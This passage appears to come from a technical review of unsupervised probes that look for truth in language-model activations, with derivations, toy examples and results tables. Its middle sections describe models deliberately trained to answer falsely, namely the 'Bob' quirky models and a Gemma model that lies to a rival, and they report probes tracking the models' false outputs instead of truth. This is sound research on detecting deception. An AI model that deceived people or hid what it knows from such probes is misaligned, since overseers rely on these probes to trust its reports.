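The midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues, (λ − 1)D + λM, weighs the mean squared displacement D against the mean squared pair sum M. It turns out to contain both CRC-TPC and a target that removes the reward for variance. To see this, take a direction θ of length one, write a and b for the two projections of a pair, and define two averages over all pairs:

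V = mean of (a² + b²)
C = mean of ab

Expanding the squares gives D = V − 2C and M = V + 2C. Substituting these into the loss gives

L = (λ − 1)(V − 2C) + λ(V + 2C) = −[(1 − 2λ)V − 2C]

Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising (1 − 2λ)V − 2C. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any data. Changing λ changes the weight on the variance, V, but not the term −2C, which rewards opposite projections.

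| λ | Quantity maximised | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | V − 2C | CRC-TPC |
| ½ | −2C | Difference-relative contrast |
| 1 | −V − 2C | Smallest pair sum, including flat directions |

The target rewards variance as such when λ is below ½ and penalises it when λ is above ½. The values that best imitate CCS, 0.90 to 0.99, are far above ½, but they are compatible with the finding that CCS tends towards directions of high variance. A high λ penalises the variance that the members of a pair share and still rewards the variance that separates them. For example, if the projections of every pair are exact opposites, then b = −a, −2C equals V, and the target becomes 2(1 − λ)V, which grows with the variance for any λ below 1.

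### An example with two directions, and a third

Take four questions whose right answers are "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "No". The first two are about cooking and the last two about law. Suppose that the activations contain a truth direction with the projections

a = (1, −1, 1, −1), b = (−1, 1, −1, 1)

and a topic direction with the projections

a = (6, 6, −6, −6), b = (3, 3, −3, −3)

Both texts in a cooking pair have positive projections on the topic direction, but the "Yes" text's projection is twice as large. Normalisation has no effect here because each group already averages zero.

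The displacements along the truth direction are 2 or −2, so D is 4. Along the topic direction they are 3 or −3, so D is 9, and CRC-TPC selects the topic direction. Its answers will be "Yes" to everything about cooking and "No" to everything about law, or the reverse. Relative contrast selects the truth direction instead. For truth C is −1, so −2C is 2, while for topic C is 18, so −2C is −36.

The loss is 4λ − 4 for the truth direction and 90λ − 9 for the topic direction. The two are equal at λ = 5/86, or about 0.058, and above that value the truth direction has the lower loss. A small penalty on the pair sums is therefore enough to reject a topic direction with such large midpoints.

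Laurito and colleagues describe one way that a property shared by both texts, such as their topic, can still affect the displacement between them. Suppose that adding "Yes" rather than "No" raises some coordinate by 3 in questions about cooking and by 1 in questions about law. Normalisation subtracts the average effect of 2, leaving 1 for cooking and −1 for law, so the displacements carry information about the topic. This can happen whenever the model represents a combination of the topic and the answer word along its own direction.

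Some of these combinations are much harder to exclude than the topic direction above. Suppose that each prompt also contains someone's opinion, which is "Yes" for the first two questions and "No" for the last two. The model may represent whether the proposed answer agrees with that opinion. Agreement changes within every pair, because if "Yes" agrees then "No" does not. An agreement direction could have the projections

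a = (2, 2, −2, −2), b = (−2, −2, 2, 2)

and the three directions then compare as follows.

| Direction | D | M | V | C | −2C | D / V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Topic | 9 | 81 | 45 | 18 | −36 | 0.2 |
| Agreement with the opinion | 16 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 8 | 2.0 |

Agreement scores better than truth at every λ below 1, and the two tie at λ = 1. They also tie on the ratio in the last column, which does not depend on the size of the projections. Relative contrast can exclude a rival feature that the members of a pair share, however prominent it is, but not one that reverses within the pair as truth does.

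### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem wanted the pair sums to be small relative to the spread of the activations. Their version of relative contrast adds the two activations of a pair and also subtracts one from the other. Along a truth direction, the variance should shrink under addition, which cancels whatever reverses between the two activations, and grow under subtraction, which cancels whatever they share. The method searches for the direction along which the variance changes most.

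One can measure the change as a difference. In the notation above, subtraction changes the variance from V to V − 2C, a gain of −2C, and addition changes it from V to V + 2C, a gain of 2C. The direction in which subtraction adds most variance is therefore the same one in which addition removes most. Schouten and Bloem call this target difference-relative contrast. If X⁺ is the matrix with one "Yes" activation in each row and X⁻ the matching matrix for "No", the problem is to solve

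−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) w = μ w

This equation is an eigenproblem, meaning that the matrix only stretches the vector w by a factor μ. The vector w is an eigenvector and μ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length one, is the unit vector that maximises −2C. Standard software finds it exactly, without a random start or a learning rate.

The same target has a geometric interpretation. An earlier method, Contrast Consistent Reflection, fits a mirror through the origin so that the reflection of each "No" activation falls as close as possible to its "Yes" partner. Schouten and Bloem show that the mirror that minimizes the squared distance between the reflections and their partners is perpendicular to the difference-relative direction.

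Ratio-relative contrast instead measures the change as a ratio. It maximises (V − 2C)/V, which is 2 if the projections of every pair are exact opposites, 0 if they are identical, and otherwise in between. Like bimodal salience search, it does not depend on the scale of the activations along a direction, but this means a direction with little variance can score as well as one with a lot. The ratio can also overfit when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, because there is usually some direction along which every pair in the training data happens to sum to zero.

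Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to distinguish the separating direction from the moving direction, but neither formulation can do this because the sums and differences always lead to the same solution.

They tested both targets on nine data sets with activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, once at the answer token and once at the period after it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the CCS figures are medians of thirty random starts.

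| Data set | CCS, answer | CRC-TPC, answer | Difference, answer | Ratio, answer | CCS, period | CRC-TPC, period | Difference, period | Ratio, period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
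| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 82 | 73 | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 47 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On the five easiest data sets, the choice of target makes little difference at the answer token. At the period token, CRC-TPC falls to 51–56% on three of them (comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews), while relative contrast reaches 93–99%.

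The truth direction was still there in these cases, but it no longer had the most variance. On cities the second principal component of the displacements classifies 97% of the statements correctly, on Amazon reviews the second reaches 92%, and on comparisons the fourth reaches 94%. Schouten and Bloem think the top component in these cases is a direction of high variance overall, like the topic direction in the example. These failures are the clearest qualification of Emmons's argument, because all the methods used the same pairs, yet one target found truth and another did no better than chance.

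The eigenproblems improve on CCS more in stability than in accuracy. Their accuracy is almost identical to that of CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls between its worst and best runs where CCS depends on the random start. On SNLI at the answer token, CCS ranges from 49% to 90%, and the eigenproblems reach 82% and 73%, both below the CCS median. On EntailmentBank at the period token, CCS ranges from 48% to 94%, and the eigenproblems reach 89% and 90%. No target scores far above chance on COPA or RTE. These results all come from one layer of one model.

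Not all the evidence favours removing the reward for variance. Fry and colleagues selected twenty values of λ for accuracy, and none lies between 0.34 and 0.71. Values near ½ were therefore never the best, though they do not report how much less accurate those values were. EleutherAI gave variance and negation consistency separate weights and found that variance helped and consistency could do harm, although the effects were small.

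### What the eigenvalues reveal

An eigenproblem yields a set of orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly values along that direction reverse within the pairs. If the pairs differ only in truth, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern on Amazon reviews. On SNLI the eigenvalues decline gradually, and they are generally less concentrated for data sets where CCS is unreliable. A flat series of eigenvalues is therefore a warning, available without labels, that the pairs do not isolate a single feature.

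Choosing the direction with the largest eigenvalue can fail, as it does on COPA. Each question in this data set gives a short event and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. For example, one event is "The host served dinner to his guests", and the choices are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Two eigenvalues stand out from the rest, and the direction with the larger one classifies only 53% of the answers correctly, close to guessing.

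To find out what this direction represents, Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the most extreme projections. The direction appears to separate unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The hungry guests have a projection of 3.2 and the gracious guests −2.3. Confronting a man who jumps a queue has a projection of 2.3 and smiling at him −2.9. When a scientist conducts an experiment, fabricating her data has a projection of 3.9 and validating her theory −2.9. Pairs without such a contrast have projections near zero. When someone pushes the gas pedal, for example, the car may accelerate (0.04) or its door may open (0.33).

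The direction with the second-largest eigenvalue predicts the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of the thirty CCS runs and 55% for the median run. So the model represents something about plausibility, and the one-direction methods mostly missed it because the two answers often differ in sentiment as well.

This is good evidence that the eigenvalues can reveal a badly built data set. However, Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction by reading examples and did not test it against sentiment labels. The eigenvalues also show only that there are two candidate directions, and labels were needed to establish which one tracks the right answer.

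The check can also miss a problem. In the example with the stated opinion, −2C is 8 for agreement and 2 for truth. One value stands out, just as on Amazon reviews, and the eigenvalues alone don't show that it belongs to the opinion. The check detects competition between features of similar strength, so it is least useful when a rival feature dominates.

If a property that competes with truth is known in advance, researchers can vary it on purpose. Schouten and Bloem did this with polarity, the presence or absence of a negation. For each city they wrote four statements, which affirmed or denied that it lies in the correct country or in an incorrect one, and looked for directions along which the variance shrinks when all four activations are added. They found three directions. The first separates true statements from false ones, the second separates statements by whether they would be true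 without any negation, and the third separates affirmations from denials. This replicates Bürger and colleagues' finding that truth and polarity share a subspace, but the method requires someone to know about the second property and write the extra statements.

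## Invariance to paraphrase, and a test on models trained to err

Paraphrase invariance is the requirement that a probe give every rewording of a statement the same score, since rewording a statement, unlike negating it, doesn't change whether it is true. If "Ice floats on water" is true, then so is "Water can hold up a piece of ice". Many rival features, such as length, word order and the presence of a particular word, fail this requirement because they change when a sentence is reworded. Relative contrast cannot reject features that reverse within a contrast pair just as truth does, but a search that uses paraphrase invariance could reject some of them.

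EleutherAI added paraphrase invariance to the CRC-TPC target and called the result VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. VINC-S adds an optional supervised term. The argument for invariance comes from computer vision, where a picture of a cat still shows a cat when the lighting changes. Image classifiers often improve when training penalises them for changing their answer after such an alteration. Mallen and colleagues also list invariance to paraphrase among the properties that might identify truth in a model, though they admit they have no robust philosophical definition of truth to test against.

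### The terms of VINC

Take n yes-no questions and write each of them in k ways, so that each question has k "Yes" texts and k "No" texts. EleutherAI calls a group of texts with nearly the same meaning a cluster, and the average of its activations is the cluster's centroid. Let x̄ᵢ⁺ be the centroid of the "Yes" texts of question i, and x̄ᵢ⁻ the centroid of its "No" texts. For a direction w of length one, the target uses three numbers:

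V = variance of w·x̄ᵢ⁺ over the questions, plus variance of w·x̄ᵢ⁻
C = covariance of w·x̄ᵢ⁺ and w·x̄ᵢ⁻ over the questions
W = average variance of the scores inside a "Yes" cluster, plus the same for "No" clusters

V and C are the ingredients of CRC-TPC and relative contrast, computed here from centroids instead of single activations. W is new. It is zero if all the paraphrases of each statement get the same score. VINC maximises

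αV − βW − 2γC

where the weights α, β and γ are zero or positive. The invariance term cannot work alone, because flat directions satisfy it as easily as they satisfy the consistency term of CCS.

Suppose each question has two wordings. Along the truth direction, correct texts score 1.1 in one wording and 0.9 in the other, and incorrect texts score −0.9 and −1.1. A second direction responds to a combination of wording and answer word. Its scores are 5 and −1 for the two "Yes" texts of a question, and −5 and 1 for the two "No" texts, with all signs reversed for half the questions. A third direction represents agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt. Its scores are 2.1 and 1.9 for texts that agree, and −1.9 and −2.1 for texts that disagree. With α and γ set to one, the three directions compare as follows.

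| Direction | V | −2C | W | Target at β = 0 | Target at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 | 3.98 |
| Phrasing | 8 | 8 | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Agreement with the opinion | 8 | 8 | 0.02 | 16 | 15.98 |

Truth scores better than phrasing once β exceeds about 0.67. It does not score better than the opinion at any value of β, because rewording the question does not change the opinion stated in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues mention that truth is also invariant to subjective preferences, but VINC has no term for this, the invariance needed here.

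Using centroids already reduces the effect of phrasing. The mean squared displacement along the phrasing direction is 16 with centroids, but would be 52 if one computed displacements from the individual pairs. Along the truth direction, it is 4 either way. Averaging over more paraphrases would reduce the effect of phrasing further, even with β at zero.

The supervised term applies when some of the examples have trustworthy labels. Let x̄_T and x̄_F be the average activations of the examples labeled true and false. The term, weighted by σ, rewards directions along which these averages are far apart. Used alone, it selects the difference-in-means direction, which runs from one average to the other.

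Several methods are special cases of VINC-S:

| Weights that are not zero | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| α = γ | CRC-TPC, on centroids |
| γ | Difference-relative contrast, on centroids |
| α | Top principal component of the centroids themselves |
| σ | Difference-in-means |

VINC's weights cannot be negative, so its loss can give variance zero weight but cannot penalise it. The versions of the midpoint-displacement loss that best match CCS do penalise variance, so they fall outside the VINC family.

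### An exact optimum

Each of the terms has the form wᵀMw for some symmetric matrix M, so they add up to a single matrix. Write X̄⁺ and X̄⁻ for the matrices whose rows are the "Yes" and "No" centroids, and Xᵢ⁺ and Xᵢ⁻ for the activations in the two clusters of question i. The combined matrix is

A = α [Cov(X̄⁺) + Cov(X̄⁻)]
 − β · (1/n) Σᵢ [Cov(Xᵢ⁺) + Cov(Xᵢ⁻)]
 − γ [Cov(X̄⁺, X̄⁻) + Cov(X̄⁻, X̄⁺)]
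 + σ Cov(x̄_T, x̄_F)

and the task is to find the unit vector w that makes wᵀAw as large as possible.

A symmetric matrix of size d has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one. Order them so that their eigenvalues run from the largest, μ₁, to the smallest, μ_d. Any unit vector w is a combination c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d in which the squares of the coefficients sum to one, and therefore

wᵀAw = μ₁c₁² + μ₂c₂² + … + μ_dc_d²

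This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed μ₁, and it equals μ₁ when w is v₁. The top eigenvector is therefore the global optimum, which EleutherAI prove differently, with a Lagrange multiplier. "Top" here means having the largest eigenvalue, not the largest absolute value. The difference matters because A, unlike a covariance matrix, can have negative eigenvalues due to the subtracted terms. If its eigenvalues were 3 and −5, the optimum would be the eigenvector for 3.

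CCS offers no such guarantee, because its result can depend on the random start. VINC needs one calculation and gives the same direction every time, up to its sign, which still has to be determined with labels. It is also quick, and *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) makes it the default method in its software. But VINC is guaranteed only to find the global optimum of its target, and in the example with the opinion, that optimum is the wrong direction.

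### Models that err for Bob

When a model answers correctly, a probe that detects what it is about to answer looks the same as one that detects truth. Telling them apart requires a model that can give the right answer but systematically gives a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues made such models for their Quirky Models benchmark. They wrote 12 sets of two-option questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The eight were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appears.

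| Task | Question | What Bob checks instead | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's most populous city | Small population |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high | Large numbers |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | Poor predictions by Pythia models |
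| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" | Poor predictions by Pythia models |

For example, Bob accepts 65 and rejects 55 as the answer to 31 + 24. Many of the mistakes resemble ones a careless person might make, and Bob's rule gives the right answer on some questions.

The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applies it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to rely on the probe for hard ones, where the model may be untruthful. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by the share of a performance gap that they recover:

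share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling, 0.87 on average, is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts and tested on her hard questions. The floor, 0.53, is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and scored against the correct answers on his hard questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap between them.

They also had to choose a layer. Early layers contain little information about the answer, and probes on late layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the truth. They chose the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer where a probe's improvement over chance, measured in the contexts it was trained for, reaches 95% of its maximum. For example, chance is an AUROC of 0.5, so if the best layer reaches 0.90, the first layer to reach 0.88 qualifies.

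### Supervised and unsupervised probes compared

Mallen and colleagues compared seven linear methods. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the supervised ones, accounts for how the activations spread around each class average. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered, averaged over models and tasks. The last column is for unsupervised probes trained on everything, including Bob's contexts and the hard questions.

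| Method | Uses labels | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Everything to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 81 | 68 | – |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 76 | 69 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 73 | 60 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Yes | 85 | 72 | – |
| CCS | No | 66 | 54 | 15 |
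| CRC-TPC | No | 66 | 54 | 36 |

All seven methods recover more than half the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, so the models represent the right answer even in contexts where they output a wrong one. Logistic regression recovers 98% of the gap when trained with labels from Bob's own contexts, so the activations there contain almost all the information about the right answer.

The fair comparison for CCS and CRC-TPC is with the supervised methods that use contrast pairs, because the others read the activations before any answer appears. Logistic regression on the pairs recovers 75% of the gap, an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.71 for the unsupervised methods. The deficit isn't uniform. CCS matches the supervised probe on sentiment (93% against 92%) and CRC-TPC beats it on addition (92% against 81%), but on inference both recover less than half as much. (Averages matter more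 than single tasks here. On capitals the floor and ceiling are 0.89 and 0.93, so a small change in AUROC produces an enormous change in the share.)

The last column shows that CCS drops from 54% to 15%, and CRC-TPC from 54% to 36%, when their training data includes Bob's hard questions. This happens even though the experimenters used Alice's correct labels to choose the sign. It is the most damaging result because unsupervised methods are meant to learn from questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

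A low share doesn't by itself mean that a probe tracks Bob's answers, because the average floor is close to chance. On subtraction, however, the floor is 0.37, and CCS trained on everything has an AUROC of about 0.42. This is below chance, so the probe there tends to score Bob's wrong answers higher than the correct ones.

One advantage of CCS and CRC-TPC over the supervised probes was that they nearly always worked in Bob's contexts if they worked well in Alice's. Supervised probes from late layers could work very well in Alice's contexts but track the model's false output in Bob's. A good score in trusted contexts is therefore better evidence that a probe will work in untrusted ones if the probe is unsupervised, although unsupervised probes get such scores less often.

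Mallen and colleagues point out the ambiguity behind these late-layer failures, which is that "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same label in Alice's contexts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a simple game. A prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a supervised truth probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006 averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on labelled trials of both kinds reached 1.000 on the same activations.

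The inversion appeared only in the later layers. In earlier layers, the ally-trained probe also reached 1.000. This supports the choice of an early layer in the Quirky Models test, though Jayabahu cautions that a probe in this game may read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt. The game also helps explain the last column of the table above. Adding untruthful contexts to the training data helps if they have correct labels, which separate truth from output, but without labels these contexts only add a competing feature.

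### When the wording varies

In the experiments so far, every question in a task followed a single template. Mallen and colleagues also tried mixing at least ten templates per task, differing in style and syntax. In a standardised variant, the text still varied but always ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The table shows the percentage of the gap that probes on Mistral 7B recovered.

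| Method | One template | Mixture | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 87 | 83 | 65 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 87 | 71 | 78 |
| CCS | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| CRC-TPC | 59 | 6 | 64 |
| CCS, trained on everything | 23 | −5 | 39 |
| CRC-TPC, trained on everything | 35 | −5 | 67 |

With mixed templates, the unsupervised probes become useless, while logistic regression performs almost as well as before. The information is still there, but the differences in wording apparently keep unsupervised methods from finding it. Paraphrase invariance should prevent this kind of failure. Ending every prompt the same way also prevents much of it and is far simpler. With this change, CRC-TPC trained on the full data even does as well as logistic regression trained on Alice's easy questions, though difference-in-means still does better.

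### The VINC-S sweep

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the same benchmark, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. They varied the weights of the four terms and used both the mixed and the standardised templates. Before each search they applied LEACE, which erases linear information, to remove traces of the answer word and the paraphrase. They scored each question by averaging the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores over the paraphrases.

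At the earliest informative layer, nearly every setting with a full variance term did about equally well. EleutherAI averaged over all layers to see differences between the settings, and this average includes many layers where no probe does well. The results with standardised templates were as follows.

| Setting | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Variance term, no negation term | 0.648 |
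| Supervised term only (difference-in-means) | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation terms equally weighted (CRC-TPC) | 0.611 |

EleutherAI describe all the effects as small. The clearest is that the variance term helped, which surprised them because they had considered variance an unprincipled criterion. The negation term made results worse when they averaged over all layers, and adding the variance term partly offset this. The supervised term was no better than the variance term, and perhaps slightly worse.

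They say only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". They report 0.648 for all the settings with variance and without negation, so the invariance term can't have made much difference among these. One likely reason is that every setting already averaged over paraphrases to form the centroids, averaged again to score the answers, and erased linear information about the paraphrase. The sweep therefore measured only what an explicit penalty adds to these three steps, not the total contribution of paraphrases.

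EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful" and published it for transparency. They had wanted a method with predictably better generalisation and found no evidence that any of their variants had it.

They also name a weakness of the test. Fine-tuning taught the quirky models what to output at the end of the prompt, but VINC-S reads activations one step later, at the answer that the experimenter has appended. These activations are out of distribution, unlike anything the fine-tuning covered. The models may represent Alice's and Bob's answers less distinctly there, which would make the targets harder to compare. Mallen and colleagues give the same caution about their results for contrast pairs, and add that it limits the usefulness of methods that require such pairs.

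### Whether truth in a model survives rewording

Paraphrasing a text does not change whether it is true, but it may change the model's representation of its truth, which is what the search uses. Suppose that the correct texts in the earlier example scored 2.5 and −0.5 in the two wordings instead of 1.1 and 0.9, and the incorrect texts 0.5 and −2.5. Their centroids would be unchanged, but W would rise from 0.02 to 4.5. At β = 1, the target for the truth direction would fall from 3.98 to −0.5, so the invariance term would penalize the direction it was meant to protect.

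In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect this. They altered true and false statements without changing their meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the clauses, or translating the statements into French and Spanish. They then used labels to train new probes on the altered statements, so that a poor result would reflect the representation rather than a probe fitted to the old wording. On simple, unaltered statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. In most of the ten models tested, probes separated true from false statements less well as the text became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model answered correctly. But typos and inverted clauses are harsher changes than a normal paraphrase, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewordings would make a better test.

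Results for gentler changes conflict. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction that was nearly perfect on the original questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions in all five architectures. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in Qwen2-7B the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between wordings of the same answer. But the wordings differed only in a phrase placed before the answer, such as "Simply put", and the comparison used a subspace chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The ratio shows that a direction stable under small changes exists, but it doesn't show that an unsupervised search would find it.

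Model outputs also provide some support. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) presents scenarios in which a model can recommend an honest or a deceptive option. When the experimenters paraphrased a scenario, honest recommendations mostly stayed the same and deceptive ones often became honest. The experiment concerned outputs, but if activations behave the same way, averaging over paraphrases should favour the honest answer.

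EleutherAI expects paraphrase invariance to work better on future, more capable models. This is plausible because a better model should be less confused by wording, but the evidence on scale is mixed. When Haller and colleagues compared models with a non-linear probe, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, deteriorated fastest. But larger Llama models were slightly more robust when asked directly whether a statement was true.

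### Invariance as a training loss

Paraphrase consistency has been used for longer to train the model itself. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) proposed a label-free loss that trains a model to make similar predictions for the same input under different prompts.

The negative result that EleutherAI cite comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on imperfect labels from weaker ones and tried to make the strong models more accurate than the weaker ones. In one experiment, the strong model rephrased each input, and an extra loss penalised it for answering the two versions differently. They found no improvement on a selection of language tasks. The experiment was preliminary, and they warn that they did not fully tune such methods. It also changed the model's weights, whereas VINC leaves them fixed,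 so EleutherAI are right to treat the result as only "some evidence" against invariance.

Later work on training models to answer consistently across wordings has had mixed results. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), unsupervised training on several prompt formats improved accuracy and agreement on formats the model had not seen, and more training formats generally helped. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) examined two other consistency losses and found that neither reliably beat methods that need less compute and only change how the training data is put together. Agreement between wordings doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model can make the same mistake in every wording.

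### Variance helps in one test and hurts in another

The sweep seems to contradict the experiments of Schouten and Bloem. EleutherAI found that variance was the useful part of VINC and that the negation term did harm. But relative contrast, which is that negation term used alone, succeeded in Schouten and Bloem's experiments on three data sets where CRC-TPC failed.

The two tests measure different things, since a direction can be the most accurate one within a data set and still transfer badly. Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy within a data set, at one middle layer of Llama-2-7B and with no untruthful persona. EleutherAI measured transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, averaged over every layer of many models.

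One possible explanation is that in layers with little information about the answer, many weak directions reverse within the pairs by accident, and a target that rewards only reversal may choose one of them. Rewarding variance as well would then steer the search towards something the model represents strongly. Another possibility is that the negation term favours the model's upcoming answer, which is indistinguishable from truth for Alice but differs from it for Bob. The first explanation fits the results of Mallen and colleagues better, because they found that CCS and CRC-TPC rarely did well for Alice and badly for Bob. When the probes did badly for Bob, they had mostly done badly for Alice too. Schouten and Bloem would not have seen this weakness, because they used a middle layer and data sets where truth was easy to find.

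The prompts differ too. Questions within a quirky task are often nearly identical apart from a city or a few numbers, so there is little variation in topic or style to mislead a search for variance. Amazon reviews, on which CRC-TPC failed at the period token, vary in both topic and style. How much the variance term helps therefore probably depends on how much else varies in the texts. Testing both targets on the same layers and prompts, for Alice and for Bob, would show whether the layers or the prompts matter more.

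## Consistency requirements other than negation

Negation and paraphrase link texts that answer the same question, but a method can also use links between different items. Contrast-consistent ranking uses the order of a list, polarity-aware probing uses pairs of opposed statements, and internal coherence maximisation searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another. Contrast-consistent ranking and internal coherence maximisation change what the search optimises, while polarity-aware probing changes only how the result is evaluated.

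### Rankings

A model may represent how large countries are, as well as which statements about them are true. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents contrast-consistent ranking (CCR), which looks for a direction along which items fall into the right order, without using that order as training data. Even a short list provides many pairs, since eight items form 28.

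The simplest version keeps the CCS loss and changes only the questions, to ones such as "Is Russia larger than China?", so the model has to process every pair of items. The versions that need less computation process each item once, in a sentence such as "The size of China is" followed by a masked word. The probe turns the activation at that word into a score s between 0 and 1.

The pairwise objective compares the scores of two items, A and B:

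min{ max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) }

Stoehr and colleagues set the margin m to 0.2. The probe can score either item higher, but the two scores must differ by at least m to avoid a penalty. The penalty simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|), so scores of 0.5 and 0.9 incur no penalty, while scores of 0.5 and 0.6 incur a penalty of 0.1.

The triplet objective adds a third item, C, and compares its distances to the other two. It simplifies in the same way, to

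max(0, m − | |s_C − s_A| − |s_C − s_B| |)

and requires C to be clearly closer to one item than to the other. This has an odd side effect. If three items score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle one is equally far from its neighbours, and the loss for that item takes its highest value, 0.2, although the order may be perfect. A further term stops C from collapsing onto the nearer item.

The ordinal objective applies to the whole list at once. All the ranks share one direction θ, but each rank k has its own bias, so item n has a row of scores σ(θ·xₙ + b_k), one for each rank. In a list of four, the item with rank 3 should have the row 1, 1, 1, 0. If every item has a different rank, the columns of the table of scores add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The consistency term pushes the columns towards these sums, and the confidence term pushes each entry towards 0 or 1. Stoehr and colleagues designed this objective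 to avoid circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, only separate yes-no comparisons can produce such results, because giving each item a single score always produces an order.

Some invented scores show what the pairwise objective can exclude.

| Feature | Russia | Canada | Brazil | India | Average loss over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
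| Population | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lies in the Americas | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The objective penalises a feature with only two values, because such a feature leaves some countries tied. But it can't distinguish between two graded features. Area and population satisfy it equally well, and only the word "size" in the prompt favours area.

Stoehr and colleagues tested CCR on 1,278 ranking tasks from six data sets. Some tasks depend on facts about the world, such as the heights of mountains, and others on a text in the prompt, such as a set of product reviews. They compared CCR with three ways of prompting a model: asking about each pair, asking for a rating of each item from 0 to 10, and asking it repeatedly to pick the next item from the list. CCR ranked items better than prompting did on DeBERTa and GPT-2, which each have little more than 100 million parameters.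 The gap was smaller on MPT-7B, where CCR did at least as well as prompting. The triplet objective was the best CCR variant on average. When trained on some rankings and tested on others, CCR did nearly as well as supervised probes.

The scoring was lenient because it reversed a predicted order whenever the reverse was more accurate. If the scoring makes this choice separately for each list, a random order of four items gets 69% of the pairs right on average.

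Stoehr and colleagues also answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection that CCS may find whatever feature is most salient. They argue that CCR is less affected because its purpose is to predict rankings well, which they checked on unseen lists. This narrows the method's aim but doesn't remove the problem. None of the six data sets was deliberately built to include a rival order alongside the right one. If a prompt included somebody's own ranking of the countries, that ranking could satisfy all the objectives as well as the true ranking does.

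### Polarity

Sadiekh and colleagues' polarity-aware probing pairs a harmful statement with a safe one. In a concurrent pair, the statements are worded differently, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In an antagonistic pair, they differ by a negation, as in "Immigrants all want to change our way of life" and "Not all immigrants want to change our way of life". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four texts per pair.

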